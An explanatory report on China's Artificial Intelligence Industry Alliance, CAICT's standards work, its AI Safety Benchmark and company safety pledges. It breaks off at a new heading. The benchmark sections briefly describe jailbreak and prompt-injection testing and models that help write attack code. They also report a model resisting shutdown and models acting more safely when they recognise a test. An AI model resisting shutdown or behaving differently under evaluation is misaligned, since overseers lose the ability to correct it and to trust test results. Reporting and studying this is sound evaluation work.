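# Wang Zhiqin and the governance work of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

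## What is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, and how is it organised?

Wang Zhiqin (王志勤) is a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and leads China's promotion group for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. CAICT runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟), which has more than 1,400 member organisations, most of them companies. The alliance writes voluntary technical specifications for AI, tests AI models for safety and collects safety pledges from developers.

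Industry alliances (产业联盟) are a common instrument of Chinese industrial policy. *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) describes them as platforms through which the state coordinates companies, universities and local governments around its own priorities. Typically, a government sponsor sets up the alliance, helps fund it and supervises its decisions. China had 83 AI alliances in 2017 and 190 in 2019. Some cities tie funding to participation. In Hangzhou, for example, a company must take part in the local technology alliance to qualify for certain research subsidies. The AIIA is the leading national AI alliance.

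### A ministry's institute and its alliance

CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees Chinese industry and telecommunications. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 study of possible Chinese equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes, identified CAICT as a promising partner on evaluations. CAICT has tested other organisations' AI systems since 2018, and according to the study, it "likely" has a high degree of influence over the industry because it leads the alliance.

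Sources differ on how separate the alliance is from CAICT. According to SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024), written by a European-funded office that follows Chinese standards, CAICT hosts the alliance's secretariat. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says CAICT manages the alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the alliance part of CAICT when discussing the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. MIIT's *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, the plan for the ministry's own AI standards committee, also places that committee's secretariat at CAICT and calls on the committee to work with industry alliances so that companies adopt its standards.

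Ministries founded the AIIA and a ministry's institute runs its daily business, whereas the members of an ordinary trade association fund their association and choose its leaders. Like such an association, the AIIA passes companies' views to government. It is not a regulator, so it cannot license a model or fine a developer, and no company has to follow its specifications. The ministries and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issue the binding rules.

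The alliance can offer access to officials and investors and, at times, money. Luong and Arnold give the example of iDeepWise, a small company that won the alliance's medical AI competition in 2018. It received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund.

Luong and Arnold also examined the alliance's published membership list from March 2020. Of 567 members, 511 were companies, 27 of them subsidiaries of foreign firms, which is consistent with the alliance's description of itself as "driven by the market and dominated by companies". State-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the 28 vice-chair seats, but only 19 percent of board seats and 9 percent of ordinary memberships. Luong and Arnold think it reasonable to assume that the alliance follows the central government's priorities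 where these diverge from the industry's. They infer this from the makeup of the leadership and do not document a case in which the state members outvoted the private ones. The list is also old, and the alliance has more than doubled in size since.

### Founding and first structure

The alliance dates from 13 October 2017. Three months earlier, the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set goals up to 2030 and asked companies, universities and research bodies to form a national AI alliance. Cheng (2017) reported on the inauguration for *China Daily* in *China calls for AI alliance*. Lin Nianxiu, a deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, spoke there of an "urgent need for companies and institutes to unite". More than 240 of them had already joined. Four central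 bodies sponsored the alliance: the planning commission, MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Cyberspace Administration.

*What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, a set of slides Wang Yuntao presented on behalf of CAICT the following winter, describes the alliance's first structure. According to the slides, the alliance had 241 members on 8 November 2017: 14 vice-chairs, 140 council members and 87 regular members. The general meeting was the highest body, with a council below it, then a steering committee, an expert committee and the secretariat. Ten groups carried out the work, one of them a general group and the others dealing with matters such as policy, standards, intellectual property, evaluation and security.

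Testing was one of the alliance's first areas of work. Within two weeks of its founding, the alliance held workshops on a benchmark for AI chips and on evaluating smart speakers. In January 2018 it held two more on evaluating AI security products.

### Structure and size today

The general meeting continues as the plenary meeting, where members hear reports, receive new publications and see new groups launched. The secretariat remains at CAICT. A General Group, whose head presents the annual report, appears to continue the general group of 2017. In 2025 the alliance added a top-level Strategic Committee. Its chair, Wang Jiangping, is a former vice minister of MIIT, and one of its vice-chairs comes from the state-owned operator China Mobile. The committee's make-up is therefore much the same as that of the alliance's vice-chairs in 2020.

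The working groups and committees sit below these. In November 2024 SESEC counted 36 and sorted them into 11 technical groups (chips and evaluation, for example), 15 for industries such as finance, medicine and energy, and 10 special groups for cross-industry matters, including data, technology ethics and security governance. A committee seems to rank above a working group, since when the group on intelligent software engineering became the Software Intelligence Committee in 2025, the alliance described the change as an upgrade.

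In its latest annual report, presented in February 2026, the alliance reported that it had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, and that it had added 337 members during 2025. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* summarises the report.

| Date | Members | Groups | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2017–18 | 241 | 10 | Wang Yuntao |
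| 2020–21 | 630 reported, 567 listed | 10 | Luong and Arnold |
| November 2024 | 1,102 | 36 | SESEC |
| February 2026 | 1,439 | 45 | SESEC |

The newest total is exactly the 1,102 members of November 2024 plus the 337 newcomers. Either no organisation left in more than a year, or the alliance does not subtract those that do, so the total is probably better read as the number of organisations admitted than the number active. The growth in groups is hard to trace in full because the alliance named only three new ones for 2025: agriculture and rural areas, smart ports, and AI application service providers.

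In 2025 the alliance held 223 events and published 13 research reports and 58 technical specifications.

### The plenary meetings of 2026

The alliance held its 16th, 17th and 18th plenaries between February and August 2026. At each, an official from MIIT's science and technology department set out what the ministry wanted.

At the meeting in Beijing on 3 February, that official was Gan Xiaobin. Gan told more than 300 delegates that manufacturing was the main arena for AI and listed four priorities, the last of which included new security tools and stronger self-regulation by industry. Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, then presented the alliance's plans for the year. These included a national testing and validation platform and help for companies expanding abroad, and also ended with self-discipline and security. Wang Jiangping explained the government's action plan for AI in manufacturing.

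The alliance released six pieces of work that day. One was version 2.0 of the AI Safety Benchmark, its test system for large models. Two were governance research reports, one on AI security practice and one on how industries should govern their algorithms. The others were a tool for benchmarking AI hardware and software, a roadmap for AI agents in insurance and a practical guide to applying AI. The meeting also launched a joint initiative on "green AI", whose aims include energy-saving computing infrastructure and related international standards. Safety was one part of a programme that was mostly about getting AI into use.

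The 17th plenary, on 9 April in Wuhan, focused on standards. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* reports speeches from the two formal standards bodies that work with the alliance. Wei Kai, who had presented the alliance's annual report in February as head of its General Group, spoke as secretary general of the ministry's AI standards committee. Yu Xiaohui warned of data privacy risks and the abuse of permissions, and argued that safety governance had to advance alongside deployment. Working groups on AI-native technologies, intelligent transport and autonomous driving, and intelligent terminals (phones, computers and other devices with AI built in) started work at the meeting. SESEC expects the alliance to act as a "critical link" between industry and MIIT.

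Gan spoke again at the 18th plenary, in Beijing on 18 August. TMTPost's *工信部甘小斌：加快智能芯片等关键核心技术攻关*, a short notice credited to the alliance, covers only this speech. Gan again listed four tasks: core technology (such as AI chips), applications, the industrial ecosystem and safety governance. He was more specific about safety than in February, saying the ministry would start a pilot scheme for ethics reviews and build a safety mechanism covering the whole life cycle of an AI system. He also called for influential "de facto standards", which companies follow because the market has settled on them, not because the state requires them. The alliance is well placed to produce these because it issues voluntary specifications.

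Neither SESEC nor TMTPost mentions a vote or an objection from the floor at any of the three meetings, although such brief accounts would be unlikely to. In their descriptions, the ministry and CAICT use plenaries to tell members where policy is going and to give them new tools. Any bargaining among members presumably happens in the groups.

### The Security and Safety Governance Committee

The Security and Safety Governance Committee does most of the alliance's specialised work on AI risk. The alliance already had a security group in 2017, but it is unclear whether the committee grew out of that group or exactly when it was founded. The committee was active by November 2024, when SESEC listed its projects. Two were reports, on best practices in AI security and on uses of AI in cybersecurity. Three were technical specifications, covering security requirements for platforms that run AI agents,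 security requirements for large models in finance, and controls for code security in connection with large models. The alliance's groups for technology ethics and for policy and regulation had their own projects, including a guide to ethics management for generative AI products.

*Naying Hu*, a short profile from AI Standards Hub, lists Hu Naying of CAICT as head of the committee's Governance Group. The group's name suggests that the committee has others, but it is unclear which ones.

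The committee's English name uses both "safety" and "security" to translate one Chinese word, *anquan* (安全). The Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity both end in *anquan*, and Chinese speakers also use the word for AI safety. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the word also carries political weight, because a balance between development and *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before AI safety had become an established international field.

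CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on the governance of AI *anquan*, shows how broad the word is. Its preface compares AI *anquan* with the older "network *anquan*" and "data *anquan*", and says the AI kind is harder to test for and its defences are still exploratory. Chinese uses the same word for all three, while an English reader would tend to call the first safety and the other two security. When the alliance announces a "safety" benchmark or a "security" requirement, the English word may therefore be the translator's choice. Readers have to judge from the content which is meant, and the committee's 2024 projects lean towards what English speakers would call security.

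### How a new committee starts: smart entertainment

On 3 September 2026 the alliance founded a committee for "smart entertainment", an event that shows in some detail how such a body is formed. Caijing's *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026) is labelled as company publicity, so it is good evidence for names and procedure but poor evidence for how well the participants agreed.

CAICT helped lead the preparation. Shi Lin, who directs the safety governance department of CAICT's AI institute, described the preparatory work to nearly 200 guests in Beijing and outlined plans for research on particular topics, industry norms, publications and joint governance by the parties concerned. Beijing Cike Culture Media, a company that co-leads the committee, promised to contribute practical experience and advance the early research for standards and technical specifications.

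Three ceremonies followed. In the first, representatives of the alliance, Cike and the expert panel declared the committee founded. The second introduced the panel. Its chair is Bi Maning, a former deputy director of a Ministry of Public Security centre that evaluates information security, and its chief expert is Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University. Two of the four deputy chairs come from CAICT, one is Cike's head of legal affairs, and one belongs to the China film editing society.

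The core members named at the last ceremony include television producers such as Daylight Entertainment, talent agencies such as Yuehua and Emperor Entertainment, the video platforms iQiyi, Tencent Video and Kuaishou, the AI developers SenseTime and MiniMax, and several law firms.

These companies do business with one another in areas where the law is not fully settled. AI can now generate an actor's face and voice, and the speakers repeatedly discussed who must consent to that, who owns the result and how to label it. An Emperor executive wanted each kind of use of a performer's digital double to require separate authorisation, and the agency to have a right of review. The head of product at Kling, Kuaishou's video generator, asked for clearer rules on licensing source material and on copyright. A CAICT lawyer explained the government's draft rules on digital humans to the guests, including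 companies that will have to follow them.

Caijing lists no performers' organisation among the core members. Actors are represented by their management agencies, whose interests in a digital double sometimes differ from the actor's.

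## What part does Wang Zhiqin have in the alliance, and what has she said about it?

Wang Zhiqin holds no known office in the alliance and has made no known statement about it. Her two documented posts, vice president of CAICT and head of the IMT-2030 (6G) Promotion Group, are both outside the alliance. She appeared at a conference in both roles on 24 November 2026.

Wang may still have had some part in the alliance's work. It holds so many events that an opening address at one of them could easily have been reported only in a short Chinese notice. But her rank at CAICT is not evidence that she had a part, because the institute works on mobile networks as well as AI, and the work that sources credit to her is on networks.

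Two other people connected with the alliance share her surname. Wang Jiangping chairs its Strategic Committee, and Wang Yuntao presented slides on the alliance's first structure.

### Her remarks on 6G and AI

The November event was the 2026 Global 6G Development Conference, where Wang read out a joint declaration on how 6G should develop, backed by more than 30 international organisations and Chinese and foreign companies. The declaration said that 6G and AI would strengthen each other. *中国信通院王志勤：6G将与AI双向赋能* (Yicai 第一财经, 2026), which relayed a *Securities Times* report, presents this in its headline as Wang's view. The statement is better evidence of what the 6G group and its partners agreed on than of what Wang herself thinks about AI.

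The declaration describes a network that would combine communication with AI, sensing and computing, join ground stations to satellites, and offer data, models and computing power as services alongside the connection. A device with a weak chip might, for example, use an AI model that runs inside the network. The declaration also calls for applications that can spread widely and for profitable business models. In Yicai's short report, Wang mentions neither the alliance nor AI safety. This is unsurprising in a text about networks and doesn't indicate her opinion of either.

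Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's former president, had spoken on the same subject two months earlier, when he was already a vice minister of MIIT. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级* (2026) covers his speech of 23 September at the opening of a communications exhibition in Beijing. Yu, too, wanted AI and communications to develop together, and he called for more computing capacity and a low-orbit satellite internet. He also cautioned that the industry should study in advance how AI could transform its networks, and prepare for it, which the reported parts of the declaration do not mention. The two statements are otherwise similar, and both are about communications policy.

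### Who runs the alliance

Yu is the CAICT official whom sources connect most clearly with the alliance. According to CAICT's announcement of the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), he was both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance when he led the framework's release in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, alongside representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research institute. The framework expanded the safety pledges that the alliance had launched in December 2024.

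The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted that session. It is a network of Chinese institutions that acts as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CAICT is a member, so Yu could present a project that began in the alliance as the wider network's work when speaking to a foreign audience. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers to warn of AI's dangers, attended.

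Yu has also given the fullest account of what the alliance is for. At the February 2026 plenary, he set it five goals for the year: a testing platform, support for companies abroad, stronger self-discipline, a collection of high-value uses for AI, and closer ties between chip and model developers and between industry and finance. In SESEC's summary, he linked only self-discipline to security and governance. He put more weight on safety at the April plenary in Wuhan. There is no comparable statement by Wang. The closest is the 6G declaration's reference to applications that can spread, which resembles Yu's goal of collecting high-value uses but concerns a different technology and a different group of companies.

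Yu has since left CAICT. The State Council appointed him vice minister of industry and information technology, as China National Radio reported in *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026) on 20 September. The notice lists the presidency of CAICT among his former posts. It names no successor and does not mention the alliance, so it is unclear whether he is still the alliance's secretary-general. Wang was still a vice president of CAICT two months later. Yu helped to run the alliance and is now near the top of the ministry that steers it. This could make it easier for the alliance to get the ministry's attention, or make the alliance less likely to disagree with the ministry, but there is no evidence yet of either effect.

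Under the secretary-general, CAICT staff divide the work by subject. Wei Kai, who has posts in the General Group and MIIT's AI standards committee, reports to the alliance's members on their work and on the ministry's standards.

Wu Tongning, a deputy director of CAICT's AI institute, often represents the institute at the alliance's meetings. Wu hosted the opening of the February plenary and spoke on 23 March at a meeting of the alliance's Data Committee, which drew more than 150 people. According to SESEC's *AIIA Data Committee Convened First Plenary Meeting of 2026* (2026), Wu argued there that the quality and governance of data determine how widely and deeply companies can apply AI.

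In an October interview with the *Qilu Evening News*, Wu explained a government campaign to cultivate AI application service providers, companies that help others put AI to use (Wang Shiyu, Li Yinting and Wang Kaizhi, 2026, *视频｜中国信通院人工智能研究所巫彤宁：AI要落地，标准要先行*). The alliance had formed a working group for such companies the year before. Wu's message, summed up in the headline, was that standards have to come first if AI is to reach practical use. Wu spoke as a CAICT official, not on behalf of the alliance.

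A department of the same AI institute handles safety. Shi Lin, who prepared the smart entertainment committee, directs the department, and Hu Naying, who heads the Governance Group of the Security and Safety Governance Committee, is a senior business executive there, according to AI Standards Hub. Apart from Yu, the CAICT staff named in sources on the alliance's current data and safety work come from the AI institute, and none of them is a vice president of CAICT. Wang may supervise some of this work, but no source describes her doing so.

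### The memorandum with the mobile operators

The alliance's work closest to Wang's own field is its agreement with the GSMA, the international association of mobile operators. The two bodies signed a memorandum of understanding on 19 June 2025 at the Mobile World Congress trade fair in Shanghai. The GSMA's *AIIA China and GSMA join forces to Accelerate Global AI Innovation* (2025) does not name the people who signed, but its description of one photograph from the ceremony mentions two men shaking hands and holding a red folder. This is weak evidence that Wang did not sign for the alliance, and she may still have taken part in the negotiations.

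The memorandum commits the two sides to exchange expertise, share pilot results and look for chances to develop products together. In China they agreed to study how mobile operators use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in fields such as public administration, customer service, medicine and tourism. The alliance also agreed to join the GSMA's LabLink initiative, and the partners were considering a worldwide competition for uses of AI in major industries. The GSMA also mentions the aim of faster standardisation but lists no joint work on safety testing or AI governance.

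At least one part of the plan produced a result within six months. GSMA's *Operator Best Practices AI Large Model Empowering Verticals Use Cases 2025* (2025) collects examples of how Chinese operators use large models and thanks the alliance for its "close collaboration". The collection is meant to show operators elsewhere what Chinese operators have done, which also serves the alliance's aim of helping Chinese companies expand abroad. Because it compiles successful cases, it is useful publicity but a poor way to learn how often such projects fail.

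## How does the alliance turn industry practice into standards and safety tests?

The alliance's technical specifications set requirements for a product or describe how to test it. SESEC counts 58 of them for 2025. A specification can later become a formal standard through two other bodies, and CAICT has built product tests on at least one such standard. CAICT and the alliance also test AI models directly with the AI Safety Benchmark.

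### The path of a standard

One of the alliance's groups drafts the specification. Companies that make or buy the products belong to these groups, so a draft can start from what they already do.

The draft can then go to TC602, the AI committee of the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), whose 14 working groups study a subject before anyone writes a formal standard on it. At the alliance's April 2026 plenary, according to SESEC, TC602's vice chair Nan Xinsheng invited papers for this preparatory work. Mature results can support a sector standard from MIIT/TC1, the ministry's AI standards committee, or CCSA can turn them into an association standard. Nan said the three bodies would establish a "full-chain" mechanism linking them, so part of the route was still only planned.

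The ministry set up MIIT/TC1 in December 2024. By April 2026 the committee had more than 1,000 member organisations and eight working groups. It had issued 23 sector standards, and another 261 were in preparatory study or formally proposed. It is unclear how many of the alliance's 58 specifications are among them.

None of these documents binds a company by itself. Under China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, only national standards can be mandatory, while sector and association standards are recommendations. A recommendation gains force when a regulator refers to it in a rule or a customer writes it into a contract.

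SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* raises the possibility of rivalry between MIIT/TC1 and SC42, a committee under China's market regulator that had developed more than 80 national and sector standards by July 2025. National totals depend on what is counted. MIIT's 2024 guidelines called for at least 50 national and sector standards by 2026, according to SESEC (2026). In August 2026, vice minister Xin Guobin spoke of nearly 200 "key standards" for AI, according to People's Daily Online's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That is far above the target if Xin was counting the same kinds of document.

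The best-documented case of a standard becoming a test concerns embodied intelligence, AI that controls a physical body such as a robot. By MIIT/TC1's second plenary of 2025, a sector standard for it was ready for approval, and work on an international version had begun at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. CAICT's AI institute had also based a product test on the standard. SESEC reports that six companies completed the first round, which covered nine real-world scenarios and seven "ontology types", presumably types of robot body, since Chinese uses the same word for "ontology" and a robot's body. In April 2026 SESEC reported that China had recently released its first sector standard on embodied intelligence, apparently the same document. If so, CAICT was testing products against the standard before its release. It is unclear whether the standard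 began as an alliance specification.

Standards on safety are less advanced. CAICT leads a sector standard on how organisations should manage AI risk, which has project approval and will cover staffing, procedures and controls. MIIT/TC1 published a guide to future safety standards in July 2025. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes the March draft, which planned standards ranging from data security to the safety of AI agents. The committee meant to complete them in two to three years. The newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, is a social enterprise that has worked with CAICT on risk management.

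In August 2026, Gan Xiaobin called for "de facto standards", which depend on companies using them, unlike sector standards, which a ministry can issue even if few companies use them. TMTPost's notice of the speech gives no details of how Gan expected the alliance to produce them. Testing is one likely way. If buyers start asking for a CAICT certificate, developers have a reason to meet its requirements, even though they are not legally required to.

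### How the AI Safety Benchmark works

CAICT and the Security and Safety Governance Committee launched the benchmark in April 2024. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* gives three reasons: researchers had produced many benchmarks for capability but few for safety, testers' methods and data differed too much for their results to be compared, and companies varied in their ability to test their own models. According to Concordia AI (2024), Wei Kai, the director of CAICT's AI institute, told a Shanghai forum in July 2024 that third-party testing was a public good that could reduce what companies spend on safety.

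The questions are in Chinese and cover text, images and video. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* put the total at 400,000 in 2024, under three headings:

- **Bottom lines and red lines:** politically sensitive content and illegal content.
- **Data security:** personal privacy and corporate secrets.
- **Social ethics:** bias, insults, public morality, physical and mental health, and "AI consciousness".

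The last of these topics includes "anti-human inclinations" and a Chinese phrase with two published translations. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates it as "appeals for rights", while the newsletter ChinAI uses "appeal for power". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same and differ by one character, and the original graphic contained other typing errors. A test for power-seeking would be closer to the fear of losing control over AI, but the study considers "rights" more likely.

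In August 2024 CAICT added attacks to the plain questions in its tests. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its safeguards, and prompt injections, which insert instructions that override the ones the model is supposed to follow. By January 2026 CAICT was reporting more than a million test items, over 20 attack methods, over 30 types of risk and more than 30 partner organisations.

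CAICT gave each model two scores in the first round. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also counts refusals:

Responsibility Score = good answers ÷ all questions

Safety Score = (good answers + refusals) ÷ all questions

A model that gives 700 good answers to 1,000 questions, refuses 200 and answers 100 badly scores 70 percent for responsibility and 90 percent for safety. The 20-point gap is its refusal rate. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent for safety and zero for responsibility, so the two scores are more informative together. Neither score, as defined, reflects how harmful a bad answer is, so a mildly rude reply counts the same as instructions for making a poison.

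Version 2.0, from February 2026, replaced the three headings with five: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. The new headings suggest more attention to how people use a model and how well its defences work. Frontier risks, those that come with the most advanced models, now have their own heading, but CAICT's report gives no results for it.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

In the first round, CAICT asked eight models 7,343 questions in 12 categories, including gender bias, violent content and dangerous chemicals. Seven of the models were Chinese, among them Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and SenseTime's SenseChat, and the eighth was Meta's Llama 2. They ranged in size from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. CAICT published the scores without the models' names, so readers could not tell whether a low score belonged to a small model or a large one.

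New rounds followed every quarter. At the end of 2024 CAICT tested nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and seven language models against various attacks. In mid-2025 Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, compared three Chinese safety benchmarks. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, he called CAICT's benchmark "the clear standout" for its regular updates but thought its scope was shrinking, because the latest round reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. CAICT reports hallucination rates above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal ones.

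Ding later withdrew the criticism about scope, which had overlooked CAICT's tests of coding models. Those tests produced the most detailed results available. CAICT's testers took code from real open-source projects, generated risky samples from it and used prompt attacks to write malicious requests. The resulting test set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages and 13 attack methods. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) lists the 15 models by developer: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT first released the evaluation in July 2025 and published it in full that November.

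| CAICT's risk rating | Coding models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

The individual figures are more worrying than the ratings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. CAICT found less potential for misuse when models explained code in words, although those explanations also contained mistakes.

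Two other results from 2025 concern reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and called this a new type of content risk. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss it. CAICT also reported that attacks tripled the harmful output of an unnamed Chinese reasoning model, a 200 percent increase that is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

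In April 2026 CAICT said that mainstream language models worldwide still had "15 to 30 percent of safety-related issues" to address, in the words of a World Internet Conference report. The percentage could be the share of test questions that models fail or the share of known problems that remain unsolved.

CAICT opened registration for another round in 2026, with tests planned for June and July and certificates to follow. The programme had grown to include AI smartphones, platforms for developing models and the use of agents to automate security work.

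### Content, security and loss of control

The benchmark combines concerns that other countries often handle separately. Its first heading grouped political content with crime, so a model could lose points for an answer that is illegal or unwelcome in China but harmless elsewhere. According to Concordia AI's summary of CAICT's November 2025 safety report, CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

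China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. The benchmark's categories support this warning. But the coding tests suggest some convergence, since they measure help with cyberattacks, which Western developers and governments also test for.

The November report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over a very advanced AI gets medium-low priority because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. For that risk, CAICT recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking makes sense for a company deciding what to fix this year, but it is less suited to a danger whose remedies may take years, because it could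 be too late to develop them once the risk looks likely.

Concordia AI was surprised that the November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which CAICT president Yu Xiaohui had previously stressed. CAICT's January 2026 governance report mentions biochemical weapons, but mainly to say that the probability of such incidents is hard to calculate.

CAICT's staff follow foreign research on loss of control closely. The January report cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. It also cites research suggesting that some models behave more safely when they recognise a test. This is a problem for any question-based benchmark, including CAICT's own. A model's answer to a question about its attitude to humans may also differ from how it acts as an agent with access to tools. The report recommends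 exploring other methods, such as disguising tests as ordinary tasks and monitoring a model's written reasoning.

### Who sees the results, and who does the testing

CAICT publishes totals and typical failures but generally not the scores of named models, so customers cannot use the results to choose a safer product, and outside researchers cannot check whether a particular model has improved. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does name models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a newer model from the company formerly known as Zhipu and calls its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Outside China, MLCommons also hides which system got which score in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a demonstration version for Chinese, saying the benchmark is still under development.

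Anonymity probably makes it easier to recruit companies, which have commercial reasons to take part. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites experts who said that companies use their results to show customers the quality of their products. A company can advertise a certificate and keep quiet about a poor result, so the public is likely to hear mostly about successes.

CAICT is also close to the companies it tests. Besides running the secretariats of the alliance and MIIT/TC1, it leads the drafting of some standards and issues certificates. In its January report, CAICT thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their support. Most of the models in the coding test were Alibaba's. Ant Group, the partner in the test of DeepSeek's R1, is an affiliate of Alibaba, which competes with DeepSeek.

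This arrangement is useful because developers know where their models fail, and an institute that helps write a requirement knows what the requirement is meant to prevent. There is no evidence that CAICT has softened a result, and its rating of 11 of 15 coding models as medium or high risk was unfavorable to their developers. But outsiders have to take the ratings largely on trust. Publishing each model's score by name, or having a second laboratory repeat the tests on the same models, would let them check.

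## How does the alliance get companies to regulate themselves?

The alliance writes a pledge, gets companies to sign it in public and then asks them what they have done to carry it out. It cannot punish companies that refuse or do nothing, but they have other reasons to sign. Customers and foreign partners may trust those that sign more, and CAICT, which follows up on the pledges, belongs to the ministry that oversees their industry.

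The alliance made an early attempt in 2019, when it released a draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline for comment. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the pledge's aims included basic principles for developing and using AI and a "fair and orderly development environment". New America's *Translation*, which adds a commentary to the same text, ranks the draft among the most prominent Chinese statements on AI ethics since 2017. It was unclear at the time whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version.

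The pledge may still have influenced regulation. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argues that the pledge and other recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If so, companies that help write a voluntary pledge may also be shaping the next regulation. But Singer does not trace particular clauses from the recommendations to the rules, and regulators could have taken similar ideas from elsewhere.

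### The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

The alliance announced its AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024 with 17 signatories. Six were large technology companies or their subsidiaries: Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and Volcano Engine, the cloud arm of ByteDance. Four were start-ups that build large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The others were the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and 4Paradigm, the security company 360, the state-owned operator China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

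Most of China's leading developers were therefore on the list. One exception was Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. According to Singer, it had a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six pledges:

| Pledge | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Safety team | Name a leader responsible for safety, set up a team to assess risks, set "risk baselines" and take precautions when releasing open-source models |
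| Model testing | Have specialists attack each model before its release or update (red-teaming), and test large models in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Data security | Watch for data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and encrypt and restrict access to users' and business data |
| Infrastructure security | Monitor hardware and software, stage simulated break-ins and prepare a response plan for incidents |
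| Transparency | Disclose its safety measures and explain what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries |
| Frontier research | Study risks such as bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied AI, and share the findings |

It would be easy to check some of these commitments, such as having a named safety leader. Others depend on the company's judgement. It chooses its own risk baselines, which only have to be "realistic". It promises to red-team a model before release, but not to publish the results or to delay the release if they are bad. A few paragraphs in a service agreement could be enough to meet the commitment to tell the public about risks.

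The testing pledge also overlaps with the law. Since 2023, developers of chatbots and image generators for the Chinese public have had to register them with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, counts 302 registered systems and describes a demanding process in which developers test their models for banned content and discrimination, among other things, and give regulators access before launch. A company that already does this has less left to do to meet the testing pledge. The pledges on safety teams, infrastructure and frontier research could do more to change what companies do, because they go beyond the content of a model's answers.

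### What the companies disclosed

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the pledges, including how they had organised their safety teams and what datasets they used to evaluate safety, so that it could compile good practices for the industry. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the American companies' plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI read the request as a sign of serious intent.

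In July 2025, CAICT and the alliance published some results on a website, as short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, calls them "relatively generic" and says they give no detailed insight into individual companies. A developer could use the summaries to see what its competitors generally do, but they are too general for a customer to check whether a particular company had kept its word. It is unclear how many signatories answered the request or whether any handed over evaluation data.

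The website listed five new signatories, bringing the total to 22. Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecommunications equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin work in cybersecurity. The additions extended the pledges to companies that build AI into devices or protect networks, but Moonshot was still not among the signatories.

### The 2025 framework and CnAISDA's part in it

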